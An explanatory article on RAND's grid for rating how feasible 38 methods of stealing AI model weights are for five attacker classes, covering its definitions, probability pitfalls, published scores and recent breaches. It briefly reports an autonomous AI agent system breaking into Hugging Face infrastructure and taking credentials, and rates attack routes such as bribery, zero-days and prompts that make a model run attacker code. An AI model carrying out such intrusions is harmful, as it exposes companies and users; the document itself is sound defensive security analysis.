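# Rating how feasible each way of stealing AI model weights is for each class of attacker

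## What a feasibility rating is and who has published one

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them over enormous quantities of text and other data until the model predicts that data well. In the largest models, the weights fill terabytes of storage. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Many leading developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let customers use the models only over the internet, so they need to protect the weights from theft.

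A feasibility rating is a judgement of how likely a particular kind of attacker would be to succeed in stealing a model's weights in a particular way. Security analysts collect these ratings in a grid, with ways of attack as rows and kinds of attacker as columns. The best-known grid is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). It has 38 rows and five columns, and each cell holds a score from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high).

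### Why a copy is worth stealing

OpenAI reportedly spent 78 million dollars on training GPT-4, and Google nearly 200 million on Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs, along with the work of gathering data and refining the training method. RAND lists only two things the thief would still need, one of which is computing power to run the model. It estimates the cost of this at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At that price, 78 million dollars would buy about 15 trillion tokens. The same passage converts the price to about 0.0065 dollars per word, which must mean per thousand words, since four tokens make roughly three words.

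A thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights combine. The architecture is harder for developers to keep secret than the weights because many employees have to know it and it is short enough for one of them to memorize. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can filter requests, keep logs and close the accounts of people who misuse it. It cannot do any of this with a stolen copy, and no one can recall the weights once they have spread. For models with dangerous capabilities, theft is therefore a matter of public safety as well as trade secrets. This concern applies only to weights that the developer has chosen not to publish.

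RAND also had a practical reason to focus on weights. Terabytes of weights are hard to move unnoticed, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, so a developer can put it behind interfaces that run the model without revealing the weights. Training data can't be protected the same way, because much of it comes from public sources.

### The rows: attack vectors

An attack vector is one distinct way to advance a theft, such as bribing an employee or exploiting unpatched software. RAND includes only steps that directly help an attacker reach the weights, gain access to them or copy them out. These steps are a subset of the cyber kill chain, which covers everything an attacker does from first preparations to the end of an operation. Many vectors deliver no weights on their own. For example, a stolen password might get an intruder into the company network, and a software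 flaw might then open the storage server. A real theft usually combines several vectors, so the rating in a single row is not the chance of a complete theft.

The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. The other five are AI-specific attacks, nontrivial access to data or networks (for example through side channels, where a device's power use or radio emissions leak information), unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates.

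Physical access is the largest category, with seven vectors ranging from covertly placing a portable device to armed break-in and military takeover. A developer that thinks only about hackers would miss these and the five human-intelligence vectors, which together make up nearly a third of the list. Two of the AI-specific vectors do not require access to the weight file. In model extraction, the attacker reconstructs a model by querying it, and in distillation, the attacker trains a second model on the first one's answers. RAND covers these because it set out to study mimicry as well as theft and copying.

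An attack vector could qualify for a row in the table in any of three ways. The vast majority qualified because the researchers found evidence that somebody had used them successfully against a real digital system. Without such evidence, the researchers accepted a vector if most of the experts who commented on it thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. Some of the AI-specific attacks and a few advanced techniques of state agencies qualified in these last two ways, so even the choice of rows rests partly on judgement.

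The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, the best-known catalogue of attack techniques, and a companion called ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. RAND borrowed ideas from both but built its own list, because a catalogue of everything attackers do would have made it harder to see how weights could be stolen.

### The columns: five attacker classes

The columns stand for "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. Each describes the resources behind one operation.

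| Class | Title | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with broad security skills | Days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad security skills | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's legitimate access |
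| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people from varied professions | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

The titles are only examples of who might belong in a class, and the definition applies where the two disagree. The same intelligence agency can therefore appear in two columns, as OC4 when it runs a routine operation and as OC5 when it devotes all its resources to one target. The classes divide a continuum into uneven steps. Budgets grow tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. An operation with thirty people and three million dollars falls between OC3 and OC4,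 so an analyst has to pick the class that fits best.

OC3 is unusual because it puts a gang of ten professionals in the same column as a single disgruntled employee, who may have no hacking skill but already has a badge and a login. The two would succeed at quite different attacks. RAND therefore scores each cell for whichever member of the class is most capable of that attack, so the column as a whole may overstate what any single attacker could do.

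By definition, each class of attacker has all the capabilities of the classes below it, so scores should never fall from left to right along a row. The small grid below uses invented rows and scores to show the layout.

| Way of attack (invented) | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs only free public tools | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Needs help from someone inside | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
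| Needs the reach of a spy agency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Each number stands for a range of success probabilities, from up to 20 percent for a 1 to above 80 percent for a 5. A developer worried about criminal gangs but not about states would look at the OC3 column, where two of the three methods are feasible.

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five attacker classes. SL1 is the protection a developer needs to stop OC1 operations, and so on up to SL5, which should hold against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A company that says it has reached SL3 is therefore claiming that a professional criminal group, or one of its own employees acting in bad faith, would probably fail to get the weights.

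The two right-hand columns mostly assume that the attacker is a foreign state trying to copy the weights in secret. A government that uses its legal and physical power against a company on its own soil is harder to defend against, and RAND warns that developers in countries where intelligence services have a record of doing this will have more trouble than the scores indicate.

### Who has published ratings

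RAND issued an interim report on securing model weights in 2023. Sella Nevo and five co-authors, one from the security company Pattern Labs and the others from RAND, published the full report in May 2024. A June 2024 revision added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and extended an appendix.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by another RAND team that includes Nevo, covers the protection of techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. To show the value of this knowledge, the team notes that for language models released between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They keep the same five attacker classes, list 44 attack vectors, and define five "insight security levels" on the same pattern. They also rename the older scale,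 so that SL1 to SL5 for weights become WSL1 to WSL5. A company might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. Protecting insights still requires protecting weights too, partly because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the techniques that went into them.

The ratings depend on which asset is being stolen. The people Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human-intelligence threats, and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class down to OC1. That is easier to believe of an idea, which a researcher can give away by accident over dinner, than of a file of several terabytes. A score from one grid should therefore not be applied to the other, even where the rows have the same name.

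### The public record of theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international panel of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so analysts can't count public, confirmed cases to see who stole weights and how.

RAND reports at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. It cites Meta's language model LLaMA, which spread online in March 2023, and a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights with people outside the company, and copies then spread further than it had allowed. The leaks show that a developer's control weakens with every copy it shares, but they are poor evidence of how a stranger would fare against a developer's own defences.

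A case from autumn 2026 comes closer to theft. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, found on 6 October that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. Its first notice reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). On 9 November the company revised this, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*). Two news reports, by 林 and by the Russian business outlet Инк, explicitly list model weights among the compromised data, whereas Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions datasets and "other AI-related data".

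Fireworks confirmed that intruders accessed parts of some customers' models. Whether this counts as a confirmed theft depends on how strictly one defines the term. The reports do not establish that anyone took a complete, working model, and Fireworks is a hosting company, not the developer of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most advanced of its time). Under a strict definition, the International AI Safety Report's finding of no confirmed thefts still stands for frontier models, and the Fireworks incident is a confirmed compromise of partial weights.

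The case is still useful for the grid because the routes are known. The first breach used credentials. In the second, on 24 October, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. RAND's list includes both routes, under compromised credentials and supply chain attacks. Investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group motivated by money, which would make the group OC3 at most. Greig reports that Fireworks connected the breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack companies' access to language models and resell it. If so, the attackers may have been after mainly computing power, not the weights.

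An intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, adds less evidence. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but does not list weights among the things taken.

So few cases cannot fill 190 cells. Few capable groups may have tried, or some may have succeeded without anyone noticing. Fireworks took about a month to find out that models were involved, even though it was looking. State operations stay hidden far longer. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats (persistent, well-resourced intruders) go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.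 An analyst who scored only from known cases would therefore rate the strongest attackers too low.

The available evidence is about the separate steps of a theft and comes from attacks on other targets. Intruders have got into American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, which shows that many of the techniques work against organisations that spend heavily on security. Those cases do not show how well the same techniques would work against a file of several terabytes on a server that few people may read from, so somebody has to judge how far the evidence carries over. RAND put that question to experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, 32 of whom it interviewed, and gave them a written definition of what counts as success.

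## Fixing the question each score answers

RAND's written definition covers much more than success. RAND wrote it so that all the experts would answer the same question, and printed it next to the scores for readers. Without it, two experts might give the same attack a 2 and a 4 only because they have different companies in mind. Anyone making a new table should write this text before scoring any cells.

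Under RAND's definitions, each score answers the question of how likely it is that a single operation, run in 2024 by the most capable member of an attacker class, would succeed with a given method against an average technology company and bring the attacker closer to the weights. Apart from the date, RAND could have defined almost every part of that question differently, and the scores would have changed as a result.

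### One operation or many

An operation can include many attempts. For example, an OC5 operation could send hundreds of fraudulent emails to a company's staff. On the natural reading of the definition, a single score covers all of them.

The alternative is to ask whether anyone in the class will succeed over some period, such as a year. RAND notes that this likelihood is higher where many operations are likely. If ten independent operations each have a 10 percent chance of success, all ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so at least one succeeds 65 percent of the time. At 20 percent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. A single operation with either chance earns a 1 on RAND's scale, but the group of ten would earn a 4 or a 5, respectively.

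This choice matters most in the left-hand columns, because weak attackers far outnumber strong ones. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), written by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, ranks attackers in a pyramid with a vast number of parties at the bottom and a few states at the top. A score of 1 for amateurs is therefore less reassuring than it seems, at least for a famous company that thousands of them might try to steal from.

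The sum above assumes that operations are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. Operations against the same company are not independent, since they all face the same software, staff and mistakes. A 10 percent chance of success could mean that a company's defence fails at random one time in ten, or that one company in ten has a weakness attackers can exploit and the other nine do not. In the second case, the chance that at least one of ten operations against the same company succeeds is still only 10 percent, because the tenth attacker faces the same defences as the first.

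Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose each operation succeeds 20 percent of the time against half of all companies and never against the other half. An expert who can't tell which kind of company this is will still give each operation a 10 percent chance, and ten operations against the company will succeed at least once 45 percent of the time. A failed operation also changes the odds of later ones, because a company that catches an intruder may fix the flaw, and an intruder who escapes notice has learned something about the network. Ten operations against ten different companies come closer to independence, although the companies probably run much of the same software, and one zero-day (a flaw the vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed) might let an attacker into several of them.

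In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, did a similar calculation for insiders. He imagined a chief executive who is 98 percent confident in each of 50 employees with full access to the weights. The chance that none leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent (Nevo gives 37), which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. He doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve that much confidence.

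Each of those employees alone would score a 1. Nevo's sum is a good argument for giving fewer people access, but it assumes the 50 employees' risks are independent, and they share an employer. One round of layoffs or one careless vetting firm could affect many of them together. If their risks are correlated in this way, the chance of at least one leak is below two-thirds, even though each person's risk is still 2 percent. The sum also doesn't specify a time period, and a 2 percent chance that a given employee leaks the weights this year is a much greater risk than a 2 percent chance over a career.

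### The company under attack

RAND scores attacks against an average technology company that has only the security mechanisms available to everyone, equivalent to RAND's SL1 benchmark. A developer with a large security team should expect lower scores, and a small laboratory with careless habits may deserve higher ones. Prompt updates help a lot against attacks on outdated software but not against a bribed administrator, so the developer has to rescore each row against its own defences rather than take a point off every row. RAND's list of required defences also draws on scores for the weaker company.

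Some rows only make sense if the victim is better defended than an average company. One is about penetrating the physical security of hardware, and an average company may have no hardware secured in this way. In these cases RAND assumes that the company has the defence the attack is meant to overcome. Without this rule, an expert might reasonably have given the attack a 5, since nothing stands in the way, or a 1, since there is nothing to attack.

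The rule can mislead readers because different rows describe different companies. Suppose a table shows a 2 for breaking into protected hardware and a 4 for using exposed passwords. The 2 assumes protection that the average company does not have, so the scores don't show that hardware is the safer part of an average company. The rule also doesn't specify how strong the defence is. An expert who pictures a weak defence will score the row higher than one who pictures a strong defence, even though both followed the instructions.

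### Getting closer to the weights

RAND counts an attack as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if other attacks are needed to complete the theft. In RAND's example, exploiting a flaw to run code on a random company device with no useful permissions is a failure, because it brings the attacker no nearer to the weights. Exploiting the same flaw is a success if it lets the attacker advance towards them.

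Counting only a complete copy of the weights as success would lower most scores, many of them to 1, because few methods deliver the weights on their own. Counting any foothold would raise scores, most of all for common hacking methods. RAND's middle position suits a table that rates methods separately, but it puts very unequal achievements on the same scale. A 4 for a stolen password and a 4 for an armed break-in would mean that both are equally likely to succeed, even though the armed group might leave with the storage drives while the password thief has only begun. The definition also has no rule for an intruder who makes progress but is thrown out the next day.

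Because each score is for a single step, readers will want to multiply them. Suppose a theft takes two steps, getting a password and then raising the privileges of that account, and each has a 70 percent chance. Multiplying gives 49 percent, which is correct only if the second 70 percent is the chance of raising privileges for an attacker who already has the password. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

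Each of RAND's scores accounts for whether the attacker could carry out the earlier attacks that the method depends on, so the scores are not conditional in this way. If the 70 percent for raising privileges already includes the chance of getting the password, the chance of completing both steps is 70 percent, and multiplying it by the chance of getting the password counts that step twice. If the analyst knows only that each step works in 70 percent of cases, the chance that both work could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. Each step fails in 30 percent of cases, so the chance is 40 percent if the failures never overlap and 70 percent if both steps fail in the same cases.

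Multiplying conditional scores would still give a vague result, because each score covers a range of probabilities. A 4 means 60 to 80 percent, so two 4s multiply to somewhere between 36 and 64 percent, which could be a 2, a 3 or a 4. A chain of steps also describes only one route, and an attacker who fails at one step can often try another way around it. RAND says that scoring each method in isolation leaves out this ability to combine methods creatively. An analyst who wants the chance of a complete theft therefore needs to ask the experts about complete thefts, or ask about each step "given that the attacker has already got this far".

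### Being able and being willing

Each of RAND's scores combines three conditions: the target has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and, when the theft requires it, the attacker is willing to do so given the cost and risk.

Dropping any one of these would raise scores, but in different rows. Even an amateur can exploit a badly configured server, so the chance of success depends mainly on how many servers are badly configured. Leaving out willingness would raise scores most for violent methods. A major army could seize an office building, and the building is normally safe because no government thinks the weights are worth a war.

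The words "when the theft requires it" matter because strong attackers, as the Defense Science Board observed, use the simplest method that will work and hide among ordinary criminals to avoid exposing their better techniques. How often they use an advanced method is therefore a poor guide to whether they would use it if nothing else worked. RAND asks about the case in which nothing else works, but its chosen victim is an average company with basic security, which would rarely force a state to use its best tools. The experts therefore had to imagine a company that is weakly defended in general yet hard to steal from in any simpler way.

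The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the American federal standards agency, has the assessor first rate the likelihood that an adversary will start an attack, then the likelihood that the attack does harm once started. The assessor combines the two ratings by a rule that the organisation has to state openly. NIST gives five example rules. The choice among them can decide the result, for example for a hypothetical attack that a state would try in 10 percent of cases and that would succeed in 90 percent of tries.

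| Rule for combining | Result | Score on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two (equivalent to requiring all of RAND's conditions) | 9 percent | 1 |
| Take the smaller, or count only the chance of an attempt | 10 percent | 1 |
| Take the average, with equal weights | 50 percent | 3 |
| Take the larger, or count only the chance of success | 90 percent | 5 |

Multiplying is the right rule for the question RAND asked, but the result doesn't show whether a 1 comes from a lack of skill or from restraint. A defender would want to know which, because a 1 that comes from a lack of skill is safer. Skills take years to build, while a government can change its mind about risk in a week. Two numbers per cell would show the difference, but the experts would have to make 380 judgements instead of 190.

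### Choosing the attacker classes

The five columns are also a choice. RAND says it combines funding, skill, workforce, existing access and infrastructure into one scale to make rough comparison possible. Other organisations classify attackers differently. The Defense Science Board uses six tiers, and NIST uses a set of separate scales. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a standard format for exchanging threat information between security teams, has its own vocabulary for attackers. The ISA/IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems define four security levels by the attacker each should withstand. *Security Lifecycles*, from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes these standards, gives the wording.

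| Scale | Levels | What puts an attacker higher | Where insiders appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 5 | More people, time, money, infrastructure and access, taken together | In OC3, with crime syndicates |
| Defense Science Board | 6 | Creating flaws in products ranks above discovering them, which ranks above using known ones | Spies who bribe and blackmail belong to Tier VI, the top |
| ISAGCA | 4 | Better means and skills, more resources, stronger motivation | Not in the definitions |
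| NIST | 5 on each scale | Capability, intent and targeting, each rated separately | As a type of attacker, rated like any other |
| OASIS | 7 for skill | Skill alone, with resources recorded elsewhere | As types of attacker, with no rank |

A single scale works if money and skill rise together. OASIS treats them separately because a brilliant attacker may have very few resources, while one with minimal skill may have the money of an organised crime ring. A brilliant loner with few resources has the budget of an OC1 or OC2 attacker but the ability of someone on an OC4 team, so no column fits. Borrowed tools cause the same problem. The Defense Science Board points out that states may use outside groups as proxies, which gives a mid-level organisation access to methods far above its level.

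A single ranking of attackers also leaves out how narrowly they target, which NIST rates on its own scale. An adversary at the low end looks for easy opportunities among a class of valuable organisations, while one at the top persistently studies a single organisation, including particular employees and suppliers. Two gangs with equal skill and money could be at opposite ends of this scale, and the gang that has picked out one AI developer is much more likely to reach the weights.

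The ratings also need to define what an attacker's budget covers. The dollar figures on the Defense Science Board's pyramid are the investment an attacker needs to operate at each tier, and they run into billions at the top. The budgets in RAND's classes are for one operation. RAND warns against estimating what a state can do from the full price of an attack, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code through the Chrome browser. A state agency that has already built the capability can reuse it for far less each time. A state operation with a $10 million budget can therefore do things that a newcomer could not do for the same sum.

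### Insiders in the middle column

An OC3 score rates the best attacker in the class, who may be the insider in one row and the gang in the next. Suppose a gang has a 15 percent chance of getting a malicious device into a server room and an employee with a badge has an 85 percent chance, so the cell shows a 5. In the next row, exploiting a newly discovered flaw, the gang has a 70 percent chance and the employee 5 percent, so the cell shows a 4. Neither attacker in this invented example is good at both, unless the gang recruits the employee. Scoring a typical member of the class would lower both cells, and scoring the two kinds of attacker separately would show which attacks each is likely to succeed at.

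The grouping also affects the columns to its right. RAND's classes are cumulative, so OC4 and OC5 operations are assumed to be able to do whatever an insider can. But a state agency that wants to steal from a company first has to find an employee and win them over, which takes time and may fail. This cumulative rule may therefore make the OC4 scores too high in rows where a badge or a login matters most.

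The grouping is useful in practice because a developer that wants to be safe from professional criminals also has to plan for its own staff, and the experts generally agreed with RAND that insiders are a significant source of risk. A developer that relied on the Defense Science Board's tiers might not defend against bribed employees until it was preparing for a major state, although a rival company or a criminal can pay bribes too. A separate column for insiders would add 38 cells and remove most of the ambiguity.

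### The gap at the top and the meaning of "top priority"

No class has an upper budget limit between OC4's $10 million and OC5's $1 billion. An operation with 300 people and $100 million is far stronger than the attacker scored under OC4 and far weaker than the most capable OC5 attacker, whose chances set the OC5 score. The developer can only conclude that the operation's true score lies between the OC4 and OC5 scores. If those are 2 and 5, that is hardly informative, and a sixth class at around $100 million would help.

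The title of OC5, "top-priority operations", has also caused arguments. In one online discussion, a participant proposed protecting weights so well that a top-three Chinese effort would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years. The participant meant one of the three most important cyber attacks of the year, but a sceptic took it to mean one of the Chinese state's top three priorities overall, alongside its own survival and above regaining Taiwan, and replied that no such protection was possible. The sceptic later accepted that the intended meaning set a lower bar, but still did not think anyone could protect a file in daily use for two years.

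Once the two had agreed on the meaning, their remaining disagreement was about security. The full definition of OC5 is much clearer than its title, and an analyst should give experts the definition. The sceptic has some support from the Defense Science Board, which concluded that the US military could not fully defend its systems against the top two tiers, and that almost any target might fall to Tier VI methods given enough time. The Board's scheme distinguishes Tier VI by the ability to run many such operations at once. RAND scores one operation at a time, so its ratings don't address this ability, but it matters to an industry in which several developers have weights worth stealing.

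An attacker can also rank differently on a scale based on aims. In MITRE's Cyber Prep method, obtaining specific, high-value information is a typical goal at the fourth of five threat levels, and the fifth is for adversaries who want to cripple or destroy an organisation's ability to do its work. A state that devoted a billion dollars to secretly copying weights would be at the top of RAND's scale but, judged by its goal, at the fourth level of MITRE's.

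The labels can mislead as well. The sceptic in that discussion began by asking which "SL5" the other person meant, since numbered security levels are common. In ISA/IEC 62443, SL3 means protection against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial control systems. The standard also doesn't give a whole system one number. According to a page by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), each zone (a group of assets with similar risk) gets seven numbers, one for each basic requirement. In the page's example, (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), the zone is rated 3 on most requirements but only 1 on the fourth, data confidentiality, which matters most for keeping model weights secret.

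## The published scores for 38 ways of stealing weights

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues scored all 38 attack vectors in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and the table below shows 13 of them. As before, a 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success and a 5 means more than 80 percent. An asterisk marks a method that they thought could change very quickly.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
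|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking employees)* | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Incorrect configuration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
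| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Backdoors built into access control systems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### How many methods each class can use

RAND treats a method as feasible for an attacker class if it scores above 1. Counting across all 38 rows gives these totals.

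| Number of methods | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring above 1 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| Scoring above 1 for the first time | 10 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| Scoring 3 or more | 3 | 5 | 19 | 29 | 36 |
| Scoring 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 20 |

The ten methods open to amateurs include all four in the compromised credentials category. They also include exploiting flaws that already have a patch, which scores a 3 even for OC1. RAND notes that ready-made toolkits let people with very little expertise search systems for known flaws, and that automated scans were finding known vulnerabilities or security issues on about 40 percent of websites. The average company, as RAND defines it, installs updates with moderate frequency, which still leaves gaps. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and a patch for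 that flaw had existed for more than two years.

An OC2 attacker gains little from having more money and time than an OC1 attacker. Only nine methods score higher for OC2, each by one point. The largest increase is from OC2 to OC3. The column totals from OC1 to OC5 are 51, 60, 101, 131 and 161, a rise of 41 points between OC2 and OC3 and 30 at each later step. If a method counts as feasible only when it scores at least 3, the number of feasible methods rises from five to 19 at the same step.

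Part of that jump comes from the gang's money and skill, and part from the insider, who is scored in the same column. Ten of the 14 methods that first become feasible at OC3 start with a 2. The other four start with a 3 or a 4: bribes and cooperation, extortion, direct physical access to sensitive systems, and physical access to devices kept elsewhere, such as an employee's laptop at home. In at least two of those, a person with a badge has an advantage over any outsider. The table does not show how much of the rise a gang would account for on its own.

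The counts are less reliable than they look. A method with a 19 percent chance of success counts as infeasible and one with a 21 percent chance counts as feasible, but rough expert estimates can't support such a fine distinction. The counts also depend on how RAND divided up the list. RAND describes intentional compromise of the machine-learning supply chain as a variation on ordinary supply chain attacks, but lists it in its own row with the same scores (1-2-4-5-5) as two ordinary supply chain rows. Merging the three rows would reduce the number of methods that become feasible at OC2 from five to three.

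### Why some rows stay flat

Incorrect configuration scores 2-2-3-3-3, so an attacker with a billion dollars does hardly better than one with a thousand. The reason is that the attacker can only exploit a mistake that the company has made. In symbols, leaving aside willingness:

P(success) = P(the mistake exists) × P(the attacker finds and uses it, given that it exists)

Money and skill raise only the second factor, the chance of finding an error that exists. If a top-priority state operation finds practically every error, its score is an estimate of the first factor, the chance that there is one to find. A score of 3 then means that about half of average companies have a configuration error that would help a thief get closer to the weights. Amateurs, with a 20 to 40 percent chance overall, would be finding between 40 and 80 percent of the errors that exist. This is plausible, because many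 such errors are easy to see. In one of RAND's examples, an attacker held nearly 23,000 databases to ransom after their owners had left them without a password. In another, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that granted more access than its creator intended. RAND's estimate for the weights of a large model is far smaller than that, so a mistake of this kind could expose a whole model.

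Extra copies of the data score differently, at 2-2-3-5-5, even though they too are the company's own mistake. By the same reasoning, the 5s imply that more than 80 percent of average companies have a stray copy that would help an attacker. RAND mentions backups, files left over from training, and copies that a researcher meant to keep only for a short time. Some of these have no owner who remembers them, and finding them takes a patient search of the network, so the score depends on how well the attacker can search.

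Two other rows level off at 4: leaving infected USB sticks and similar devices where employees will find them (2-2-4-4-4), and using prompts that make an AI model run an attacker's code (2-3-4-4-4). RAND considers the USB method likely to work unless the company has a clear rule against plugging in unknown devices or, more reliably, sets its computers to refuse them, which a strong attacker can't do much about.

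A developer can use this distinction when rescoring the table. In a flat row, most of the risk lies in something the developer controls and can check. A company that audits its configurations every week and finds nothing wrong can reasonably lower all five scores in that row, including the one for OC5. In a rising row, the same audit would justify a smaller change, because a stronger attacker may find what the auditors missed.

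### Why other rows jump

The jumps in the scores for individual zero-days (1-2-4-5-5) match market prices. RAND reports that zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each. An OC1 operation, with up to $1,000, can't afford any of them. An OC2 operation could buy one of the cheapest with its entire budget, and an OC3 operation, with up to $1 million, could buy many of those on offer. Attackers can also find flaws themselves, so price only partly explains the scores.

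RAND scores direct access to zero-days at scale in a separate row, at 1-1-2-4-5, because a defence that would stop an attacker with two zero-days may fail against one with fifty, who can disable the monitoring software as well as get past the first barrier. Few criminals could buy fifty, but a state can obtain them by law. RAND cites a Chinese rule that requires people to report newly found flaws to the government before they tell the company responsible.

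The scores in the human-intelligence rows jump at two different points. Bribes and extortion both score 1-1-4-4-5, going from barely feasible to likely at OC3. The bribery row also covers cooperation by people who already have a grievance or a cause, and disgruntled employees belong to OC3 by definition. RAND says outsiders have a better chance than many people assume, because a recruiter doesn't have to reveal who they work for. They can tell an employee who wants more openness that the files are for a transparency campaign, or present a bribe as payment for trying out a product.

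Candidate placement and organisational leverage (gaining a hold over a company, for instance by investing in it) both score 1-1-1-3-5. Both take more preparation than a gang can manage in a few months. An intelligence agency can train people for years before it has chosen a target, and RAND points out that many employers select candidates by similar criteria, so a trained agent needs little extra preparation for any particular company. Getting an agent hired and into a position of trust can still take longer than the year that defines an OC4 operation, which probably explains part of the difference between the 3 and the 5.

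Six methods gain two points between OC4 and OC5, the largest increase at that step: candidate placement, organisational leverage, access approved by a company's leaders, evading electronic locks and cameras, armed break-in, and access to air-gapped networks. Of these, only the air-gap row (1-1-2-2-4) is mainly about technical difficulty. RAND cites a survey by the security company ESET, which found 17 families of malware over 15 years that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. Air-gapped networks are also not always fully isolated. One expert told RAND that unintended communication with the internet happened about 300 times a year on secret government networks that test themselves for leaks.

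### Low scores that mean different things

Only two methods score below 3 for OC5. Military takeover scores 1-1-1-1-2 because it would probably provoke retaliation. RAND's example is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centres across the country. They were on their own territory, where no foreign power was likely to retaliate, so the example is weak evidence of whether a foreign army would do the same. Built-in backdoors in access control systems score 1-1-1-2-2 because the attacker needs influence over a technical standard or a manufacturer, and the target must use the affected product.

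Side-channel attacks score only a 3 for OC5, partly because the weights are so large. Many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through a device's power use or radio emissions, because these signals carry so little information. A short secret, such as a key that decrypts the weights, is a more realistic target. RAND's definition of success includes stealing such a key, because it brings the attacker closer to the weights. An expert who considered only theft of the weights themselves could reasonably have given every class a 1.

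A few of the 1s are hard to reconcile with RAND's own examples. Armed break-in scores 1 for OC3, but in RAND's example, attackers overpowered a guard at a data centre in Chicago and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. RAND does not identify the attackers, but hardware of that value seems an unlikely target for an intelligence service. Evading electronic locks and cameras also scores 1 for OC3, although RAND describes a group of activists getting into hundreds of thousands of security cameras and, in some cases, the networks of the companies that used them.

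These cases suggest that the scores partly reflect who usually does such things, though they don't prove the scores wrong. A score of 1 allows for success in up to one attempt in five, the activists did not enter any building, and a robbery for resale differs from a search for particular files. Extortion's score of 1 for OC1 and OC2 raises a similar doubt. RAND writes that even minor criminals can find out where a person lives and threaten them. A lone criminal would still have to pick an employee with useful access and risk a prison sentence, which may be why the score is low.

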